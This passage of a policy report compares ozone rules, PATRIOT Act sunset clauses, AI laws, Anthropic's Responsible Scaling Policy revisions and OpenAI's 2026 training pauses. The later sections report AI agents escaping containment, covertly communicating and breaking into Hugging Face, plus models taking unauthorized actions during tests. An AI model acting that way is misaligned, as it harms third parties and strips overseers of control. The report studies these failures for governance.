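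EPA then had to decide whether Detroit had met the 2015 ozone standards by its August 2024 deadline as a Moderate area. A finding that it had not would have moved it to Serious. Michigan asked EPA to exclude readings from the summer of 2023 at two monitors, including four days at one of them. Headwaters Wire's *EPA finds Detroit area met 2015 ozone standards by 2024 deadline* (2026) reports that EPA agreed and found in November 2026 that Detroit had met the deadline. EPA then took the area out of nonattainment again, with a plan to keep its air clean through 2040, according to Headwaters Wire's *EPA redesignates Detroit area to attainment of 2015 ozone standards* (2026).

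The official level depends on the fourth-highest day of each year, so excluding a few days can change it a great deal. If the four excluded days were the monitor's worst of the year, the day officially counted as fourth-worst was actually the eighth-worst.

A good argument for excluding smoke is that tighter permits for Detroit factories would not reduce smoke from fires in Canada, so a trigger that counted it would raise a false alarm about local pollution. In Shewhart's terms, the fire is an assignable cause. Opponents of the Detroit decision replied that local sources had produced most of the ozone on those days. EPA concluded that Michigan had shown a clear causal link between the fires and the ozone, but local sources could still have produced a large share of it.

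The exclusions also work in only one direction. States can ask EPA to drop high readings caused by unusual smoke, but nobody asks it to drop low readings caused by unusually cool weather, like the weather that helped Denver in 2025. Woodhouse (2026), in *Study*, reports research suggesting that wildfires are reversing years of progress on ozone. If smoke arrives most summers, it is no longer exceptional, and excluding those readings makes the official record show cleaner air than people are breathing.

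### What the rules cost and what they achieved

J. Vernon Henderson's *Effects of Air Quality Regulation* (1996) found that ozone levels dropped after counties entered nonattainment, and that polluting industries tended to move to counties that met the limit. Some of the improvement may have come from spreading economic activity over the day, which lowers the peaks that regulators measure without reducing the average much.

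Michael Greenstone's *The Impacts of Environmental Regulatory Actions on Industrial Activity* (2002) estimated that between 1972 and 1987, counties in nonattainment for various pollutants lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries, relative to other counties. Many of these jobs may have moved rather than disappeared, so the national loss was probably smaller, but workers still lost earnings. W. Reed Walker's *The Transitional Costs of Sectoral Reallocation* (2013) put the losses for workers in plants newly regulated after the 1990 amendments at more than $5.4 billion, which was small compared with estimates of the amendments' health benefits.

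Offset prices measure more directly what it costs a company to cut one more ton of emissions. In *Is Air Pollution Regulation Too Lenient?*, Joseph Shapiro and Walker compared these prices with the estimated benefits of cleaner air. In most regions the benefits were more than ten times the prices, which suggests that regulators could have tightened the rules further with benefits still exceeding costs.

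These studies support regulating areas with dirty air. They are weaker evidence for automatic reclassification, because they mostly compare places inside and outside nonattainment areas instead of following an area from one class to the next. Denver's class is also a poor guide to how dirty its air is. EPA's *Ozone Designation and Classification Information* shows that an area entering the system under the 70 ppb limit starts as Severe only if its level is at least 105 ppb. Denver, at 81 ppb, would become Severe because it keeps missing deadlines. Those missed deadlines may justify more effort, but they don't show that permits for smaller factories are the right remedy, especially where traffic contributes much of the pollution.

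### Powers that were supposed to expire

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were to expire at the end of 2005. Others were permanent from the start, including one that expanded the use of national security letters, which let the FBI demand certain records without a judge's approval.

In March 2006, after two short extensions, Congress made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent and gave the other two new expiry dates. One allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect who changes phones. The other, Section 215, let the government obtain business records and other "tangible things" for terrorism and espionage investigations. Congress also extended a "lone wolf" power from 2004, which allowed surveillance of foreign terrorism suspects with no proven link to a group.

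The 2006 renewal of the Patriot Act required the Justice Department's inspector general to audit the use of Section 215 and of national security letters. In 2007 he reported serious misuse of the letters. The power to issue them had no sunset clause, but the deadline on other parts of the law had given Congress an occasion to demand information about it.

Congress extended the three remaining powers four times between 2009 and 2011 without major changes. At the time, few people outside the government knew that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been using Section 215 since 2006 to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed this in June 2013. In January 2014 a federal privacy board reported that it had found no case in which the program made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation into a threat to the United States.

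The powers came up for renewal again in 2015, but the Senate could not agree on an extension and they lapsed on June 1. The next day Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which restored them until December 2019 but ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. The sunset clause mattered because supporters of the old program could not keep it just by blocking reform. But Congress had not examined the program at earlier expiry dates, and it did so in 2015 because by then its members and the public knew about it.

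Congress extended the powers again, to March 15, 2020. They lapsed that day because the Senate had not passed a renewal bill the House had approved earlier that week. In May the Senate passed an amended version, but President Trump threatened a veto and the bill never became law. Trump was angry about the FBI's surveillance of a former campaign adviser, which had relied on a different part of surveillance law. Even after the lapse, the government could keep using the powers in investigations that had begun before it.

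### Do expiry dates produce real review?

Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) argues that temporary laws should be the presumptive choice for newly recognized risks. A legislature knows little about such a risk at first, and a temporary law lets it decide again once it knows more. This also partly answers Przeworski's objection that governments bind themselves under pressure, because the second decision comes after the panic has passed.

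Experience with counterterrorism laws is less encouraging. John Ip's *Sunset Clauses and Counterterrorism Legislation* (2013) finds a mixed record across several countries. In Britain, control orders restricted terrorism suspects without a trial, and Parliament had to renew the government's power to impose them every year. It did so every time until the government replaced the orders in 2011. In Canada, however, two counterterrorism powers expired in 2007 after the House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against extending them. The opposition could win that vote because the government lacked a majority. Canada brought the powers back in 2013.

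A sunset clause can make a bad law more likely. Legislators who would reject a permanent power may accept a temporary one, then renew it because nobody wants to be blamed if an attack follows its expiry. Rebecca Kysar's *Lasting Legislation* (2011) adds that repeated expiry dates give interest groups more chances to lobby and make it harder for people to plan.

Sofia Ranchordás's *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014) defends sunset clauses as a way to regulate new technology under uncertainty, but only if lawmakers plan how to evaluate the law before it expires. The PATRIOT Act supports that condition. An expiry date forces a vote, but the audits of 2006 show that someone also has to collect evidence for the lawmakers voting.

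The default matters even more when the expiring law protects people. The PATRIOT Act's sunset clause put the burden on officials who wanted to keep a power, but in a safety rule the same clause puts it on those who want to keep the protection. In July 2023 the US government lost its authority to enforce security standards at high-risk chemical plants, although no one had shown that the plants had become safer. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend the program, but one senator's objection blocked quick passage in the Senate before the deadline.

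### Review clauses in AI law

A review clause avoids this danger because the law stays in force while officials examine it, but they can write a report and change nothing.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, requires them to report certain safety incidents. It also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". A frontier model is currently one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large frontier developer is one with yearly revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue.

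These are sensible things to review because their effect can change while the numbers stay the same, as with the stock exchanges' fixed point thresholds. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross the first threshold. As training methods improve, a model below it may be as dangerous as one above it was in 2025. But the department only makes recommendations, and the definitions stay as they are unless the legislature passes a new law.

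Article 112 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to assess each year whether to change the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses of AI. The Commission must also evaluate the Act more broadly by August 2029 and every four years after that. It must propose amendments only "if necessary", and it decides whether they are. Elsewhere, the Act sets a stronger default for additions to the high-risk list. The Commission can add a use that meets the Act's criteria, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months.

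The first big revision came ahead of this schedule. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, in November 2025, and it came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, gives the new dates. Duties for systems used in areas such as hiring and education moved from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

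The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. This is a reasonable argument, since a duty that nobody knows how to fulfill may produce paperwork and little safety. But postponing the duties also rewards lateness, much as Colorado gained years by predicting that it would miss its deadline. The Commission had originally proposed to start the duties once the standards were available, or on the new dates at the latest. Companies now have until those dates even if the standards arrive early.

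The same amendment also tightened the Act. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI systems for producing child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers agreed more easily to ban systems that cause a harm they had already seen than to keep the start date for general duties, such as risk management and human oversight, that might prevent new kinds of harm.

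## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: three years of revisions

A company can change its own safety policy much more easily than a legislature can change a law. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The policy relies on capability thresholds, and critics say that Anthropic moves these thresholds when its models get close to them.

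### The 2023 design

Anthropic built the policy from if-then commitments. If a model could do certain dangerous things, the company would need stricter safeguards before training it further or releasing it. Each set of safeguards was called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and ASL-3 to models that could, for example, help people make biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. Williams and Freund's assessment on GovAI's research blog, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describes a commitment to pause development and release if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

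Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required staff to compare each model with the last one they had tested thoroughly. If the new model was notably more capable, they had to assess whether it was safely below every threshold. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with a background such as an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If staff could not show that the model was safely below a threshold, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed it. Doubt therefore favored stronger safeguards, much as it favors a pause under OpenAI's 30-minute rule.

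An incident, such as a less capable model breaking into another company's computers, would not by itself raise the safety level. The level could rise before anyone misused a model, but only if Anthropic could measure what its models were able to do.

In its post on a later rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped the policy would push its own teams to finish safeguards in time for a launch, and that other companies might copy it. It also hoped to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade governments and competitors to act. It expected that no company could provide some of the later safeguards alone, and hoped governments would be helping by the time they were needed.

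Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had similar hopes. He thought company policies could become a minimum standard for regulation if there was strong political will to reduce AI risk, and might be the best protection available if there was not. A large voluntary pause was not one of the core goals.

The commitment to pause also had an exception. According to Williams and Freund, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any competitor about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

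### Eight revisions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a changelog going back to 2023. The last column of this table gives this report's assessment of each revision's effect, which sometimes differs from Anthropic's description.

| Version | Main changes | What prompted them, according to Anthropic | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | First policy | New risks could emerge quickly as models improved | – |
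| 2.0, October 2024 | Longer interval between evaluations; less specific testing rules; self-replication no longer triggers ASL-3; new AI-research threshold and internal reviews | A year of experience, including some missed requirements | Mostly loosened |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Second weapons threshold; AI-research threshold split in two; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | A need to specify which capabilities require more than ASL-3 | Mixed |
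| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Theft by insiders adds little to the risks at this level | Loosened |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No implied promise to pause; stricter safeguards become recommendations to the industry; regular Risk Reports | Unclear thresholds, slow governments and competition | Loosened limits, tightened reporting |
| 3.1, April 2, 2026 | Clearer AI-research threshold; explicit freedom to pause | Readers found the wording unclear | Mostly clarified |
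| 3.2, April 29, 2026 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | No reason given in the changelog | Tightened |
| 3.3, May 26, 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons | The old one did not match the threat well enough | Mixed |
| 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Narrower AI-research threshold; fewer employees see full Risk Reports; Anthropic must disclose redactions | Difficulty defining the threshold; a need for more secrecy as the company grew | Mostly loosened |

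Version 2.0 followed a review of the policy's first year. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it had fallen short. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, staff did not design the tests to provide the required safety margin. They also changed a test of autonomy without updating the policy. Anthropic judged that these lapses caused at most minimal risk.

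Anthropic then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval had led teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. This is plausible, and a fourfold increase in a model's effective compute, which counts both computing power and efficiency, would still trigger new tests regardless of the interval. But finishing three days late is weak evidence that a deadline should be three months later. An area that misses its ozone deadline also gets more time, but it has to accept stricter rules.

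Anthropic also dropped the fixed safety margin, saying that nobody could yet calculate one with confidence. That was honest, but uncertainty about how quickly models will reach a threshold is also a reason to keep a generous margin.

### The weapons threshold fires

In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It did so as a precaution, while still unsure whether its models had crossed the weapons threshold. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. They also included better protection for the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it.

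This was the policy's clearest success. It made Anthropic adopt substantial safeguards on uncertain evidence, without waiting for an attack. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply.

Earlier that month, however, Anthropic had reduced what ASL-3 security had to withstand. The previous version had explicitly exempted only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 exempted insiders who were either sophisticated or state-compromised. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards, was more likely to lead to this than theft by one of the few employees who might be able to steal the model.

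The argument makes sense for this threshold, and it doesn't show that Anthropic would have failed the earlier standard. Still, the company met a requirement it had just made easier. In March it had also dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it reached the level below. That promise would have come due at ASL-3. The same revision did add a higher weapons threshold.

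### The February 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic committed to keeping its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors did. More demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop foreign governments from stealing a model, became recommendations. The company also removed the statement that it would not train or deploy dangerous models unless it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Williams and Freund report that Karnofsky called the move away from implied promises to pause "the biggest change".

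In place of these promises, Anthropic pledged to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover some models it uses only internally, and in them Anthropic must explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments.

Anthropic's first argument for the change was that it was hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

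Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped, and the strictest security level in a RAND study was "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if it alone stopped to meet such standards, less careful developers would set the pace. It could have defined ASL-4 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

Williams and Freund write that Anthropic had a reason not to admit it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could require very expensive safeguards or a pause. Aviation and nuclear regulators face the same problem when they punish people for what they report. A milder response makes it easier to be honest, but it also gives less protection once a model has become dangerous.

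Williams and Freund at first viewed the rewrite rather negatively but came to see it more positively. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought an honest policy was better than a promise the company would not keep. They also valued the new reports. But they warned that Anthropic was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might weaken their own policies. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact from most reports.

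The old promise may have been more useful than this suggests. Williams and Freund acknowledge that many people had believed it, so breaking it would have embarrassed Anthropic, and that embarrassment was the penalty *r* in the earlier model of commitment. Anthropic incurred part of the penalty in February 2026, when some people lost trust in the company, but it no longer faces the same penalty with later AI models.

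### Do the thresholds move as models approach them?

The rewrite of the AI-research threshold strongly supports the critics. Under Version 2.2, a model crossed the lower of two such thresholds if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. But the company added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would have liked, and it abolished the threshold two weeks later.

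Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced both thresholds with a single threshold, which a model would cross if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic had previously defined the higher threshold this way.

The immediate loss of protection was probably small. Crossing the lower threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that addressed similar questions. But the change removed an early warning threshold just when Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that a model had crossed it.

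In February, the threshold for novel weapons covered models that could "significantly help" expert teams make weapons potentially far more damaging than COVID-19. That May, Anthropic changed it to cover models that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts such a team would otherwise need. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

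The new threshold requires more help from the model, but it also covers less destructive weapons, including those that would do only about as much damage as COVID-19. Models that fall short of it might therefore have fallen short of the old threshold too, despite the seemingly convenient timing of the change.

In July Anthropic narrowed the AI-research threshold again. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic sees or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due largely to AI and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. In the policy's example, if a normal year brings a ninefold increase in effective scale, a year at twice the pace would bring an 81-fold increase, the same as two normal years.

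Suppose that a shortage of chips would cut yearly progress from ninefold to threefold, but that AI tools bring it back up to ninefold. Without the tools, a ninefold increase would take two years instead of one, so they have doubled the pace. But overall progress is no faster than before the shortage, so the threshold is not met. Anthropic argues that the trend may just continue in such a case, whereas the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. The danger is that progress could suddenly speed up once the shortage ended. This part of the threshold also measures the pace of progress, which depends on many things besides what a model can do.

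Most of the dates in the table fit the critics' charge, but they don't prove bad faith. People examine a definition most closely when they are about to apply it, so honest corrections would also tend to come when models are near a threshold. The direction of the changes is somewhat better evidence. Honest corrections should sometimes make a rule stricter, and the main changes that did so are the second weapons threshold and the lower level of damage in the new weapons definition.

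Even the direction of the revisions may have an innocent explanation. Anthropic says it chose its original self-replication threshold to have some limit in place while it learned more about the danger. A company that starts with cautious guesses should expect to relax some of them.

Critics have a stronger case if they look at the responses as well as the thresholds, because a response can become much weaker even if its threshold stays the same. In 2023, if a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic had to have the required safeguards or stop. Under Version 3.4, crossing the AI-research threshold leads mainly to more reporting, outside review in some cases, and work toward published goals.

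Little prevents Anthropic from loosening the policy. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. One remedy would be to apply any looser threshold only to models whose training begins after the change. Anthropic could then still correct a bad definition, but not to clear a model already awaiting release.

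### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists both rewritten thresholds among the changes since its previous report. By then Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products. The Next Web reports that Anthropic considered its research significantly faster as a result, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic's clearest tests of research ability had also stopped registering improvements.

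Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also said it had no plan to release Model 2, a more powerful internal model. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic thought the safeguards described in the report made it unnecessary to pause work on its most capable models.

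The incidents exposed a gap in the policy. Version 2.2 had listed hacking as an ability that might need its own threshold. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 dropped it without giving a reason. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls it odd to leave hacking out of the core threats. Anthropic paused some training after Claude took unauthorized actions during tests, but the policy had no incident trigger requiring it to.

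METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access to nonpublic data when it reviewed the August report's section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

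Their wider study found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the uncertainty range at about 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold requires a doubling, which is near the middle of that range, so the evidence could not settle whether Anthropic had reached it.

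The review partly answers the complaint that Anthropic evaluates its own work, since METR disagreed with the company in public. But outsiders cannot easily check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could help competitors move faster.

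Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how its filings changed. In an amended prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment on November 10, it said it had determined that the threshold had been met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

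The two statements are compatible because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. The November 10 decision is also evidence against the claim that Anthropic always moves a threshold before reaching it, since the company declared this threshold met without waiting for a current model to cross it. By then, however, declaring it met did not require Anthropic to stop anything.

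### Did the policy require the November pause?

On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay describing several voluntary safety measures. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. It had also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said the delay was mainly to allow time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted it.

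Version 3.4 makes delay compulsory in only two situations, both of which depend on competitors:

- Anthropic has a model that crosses the AI-research threshold, or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
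- There is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic must then delay its own such models as needed until its protections are at least as good.

The November 10 decision may have met the first half of the first condition. But Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is hard to reconcile with clear evidence that no competitor was close. He presented the delay as one of the steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily, not as a response to better safeguards elsewhere. The policy therefore did not require the pause, but it did allow one, since it says that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

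Anthropic's condition for extending its training delay is vague. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Anthropic used a firmer condition earlier in the year, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job.

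Anthropic's investors did not seem to object to caution in this case. Its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that rumors of an encryption breakthrough at the company had spread over the weekend, and these may have contributed to the rise. One day's trading is little evidence of what a long pause would cost, but it is a reason to doubt that a pause will always lower a company's share price.

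### Amodei's proposals for slowing down

In September, Amodei (2026) had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He proposed giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, having democratic governments and industry manage the pace together, and seeking coordination with China while keeping export controls.

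In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of new frontier models, submit them to independent tests and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. The proposal closely resembles Anthropic's 2023 policy, but it would bind every American frontier developer at once. That would address the main reason Anthropic gave for abandoning its own promise, but not the difficulty of telling when a model has crossed a threshold.

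Lifland (2026), who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, agrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the government should be able to block dangerous models. But he expects disputes over its decisions because the science of risk assessment is still weak. He would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, which is easier to measure than a dangerous capability.

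Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. The aim is to prevent AI systems from building ever better versions of themselves without human involvement. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version after training each model that advances the frontier. This rule is more automatic than the November pause because the wait starts when training ends and finishes on a known date. But it finishes even if nobody has shown that the model is safe.

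Lifland's group estimated how far these measures would delay the full automation of AI research. Its median estimates were about two months for the 60-to-90-day wait and two weeks for the 14-day wait, if developers used them throughout the period of rapid progress. It estimated that the six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. Lifland thinks this last figure is slightly too low, and all the estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI speeds up research. They also measure only lost speed, while Amodei's stated reason for delaying pretraining was to improve security and alignment before it began.

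## OpenAI in 2026: two training pauses and the rules that followed

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, both times after AI models had escaped the environments meant to contain them. OpenAI's published safety policy doesn't require training to stop after an incident, so managers decided each time how much to stop and when to restart. They also tightened the company's internal rules after each pause. Anthropic delayed its next training run in November, but Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

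### What the Preparedness Framework requires

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), like Anthropic's policy, relies on capability thresholds. It covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold if it would make an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI cannot release such a model without adequate safeguards. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it would create a new kind of danger. In hacking, a model reaches this threshold if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when told only the goal.

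A Critical model could do harm before its release, so OpenAI must have safeguards during development. Until it has specified what would meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development". This is the policy's strictest response, but OpenAI largely controls the condition for resuming, because it writes the standard and judges whether it has met it. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate decides, and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

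The policy's closest equivalent to an incident trigger applies when safeguards turn out not to work as expected. OpenAI must then check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient, but it doesn't have to stop anything in the meantime.

The 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Anthropic's old exception was looser because it applied even when a competitor was only about to cross a threshold. But OpenAI's last condition is weak if the competitor has almost no safeguards. OpenAI did not invoke this clause in its August statements about slowing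 down.

### Warnings before the breach

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an internal model designed to work for very long periods had taken unwanted actions that the company's existing tests had not caught. Staff were monitoring the model, so they could pause access and build new tests based on those actions. They restored access after strengthening the model and its safeguards.

That same day, OpenAI's investigators linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. METR, which investigated with the research firm Redwood Research, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and that 700 of them took part in the attack (METR, 2026).

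According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents first gained unauthorized internet access on May 26, and an internal team noticed some of this activity within days. On July 4 the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff blocked one known weakness, rebuilt the service and let hacking tests resume. By July 8, agents had found another way onto the internet, and on July 11 they got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16. The security alert that led OpenAI to the agents came on July 19, 54 days after the first unauthorized access.

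The July repair guarded only against a repeat of the outage, and it failed within days. The leaders who handled the outage did not know the significance of what the other team had seen in May, so they fixed the damaged service without realizing that models were looking for ways around its limits. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. At Davis-Besse, too, several people had seen symptoms, but nobody connected them.

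A simple incident trigger might have helped. If the rules had required suspending the tests after any unauthorized internet access until someone explained it, the first suspension would have come more than six weeks before the breach. OpenAI has since said it is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

Outsiders have examined only part of this history. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. That period includes the attack but not the warnings in May and June or the response after July 19.

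### What OpenAI had to do and what it chose to do

After discovering the breach, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet. It then decided case by case which work could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while staff used smaller runs to check how models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

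On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not yet meet new security controls and let the rest continue. The framework required the slowdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

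Read literally, the framework required OpenAI to stop all further development if Astra was Critical and no standard existed. OpenAI's partial pause is easier to defend if its new controls counted as the missing standard. But OpenAI announced those controls in the same statement as the finding, so outsiders could not tell whether it had designed them to match the danger or to allow the work it wanted to continue. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold and was the first model designated Critical.

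| Event | What OpenAI did | What its policy required |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted actions by the long-running model | Paused access and built new tests | At most, a review of safeguards |
| Hugging Face breach | Stopped many research runs and paused some training for two weeks | A review of safeguards |
| August 7 finding on Astra | Paused Astra work that fell short of new controls | Work on safeguards, and a halt if Astra was Critical and no standard existed |
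| September 20 containment failure | Stopped training and evaluation of its most capable models | A review of safeguards under the framework, and a pause of the affected run under the August rules |

The second row depends on OpenAI's view that the models in the Hugging Face breach were below Critical. OpenAI had rated one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. A research model of similar scale, which OpenAI never planned to release, was mainly responsible for the breach. The experts who thought these models might have reached the Critical threshold had a reasonable case, since breaking into another company's servers without human direction is close to what that threshold describes. If they were right, the framework required a halt in July as well.

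OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it did not. On August 18 it said it would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment, but gave no date. On September 28 it said it was still working on a framework for its new training practices. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) appeared alongside a report that OpenAI had rated its newest models using the same High and Critical levels. OpenAI appears not to have published a new version by the end of November. The rules that changed most after the incidents were therefore internal procedures, which OpenAI can revise more easily than its main policy.

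### The August rules

OpenAI's measures of August 18 had three main parts, including a requirement for stronger isolation of any work that runs code written by a model, and new network controls. The controls were designed so that breaking into one workload or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet. They were broader than the July repair because they did not depend on knowing which service the models would attack next.

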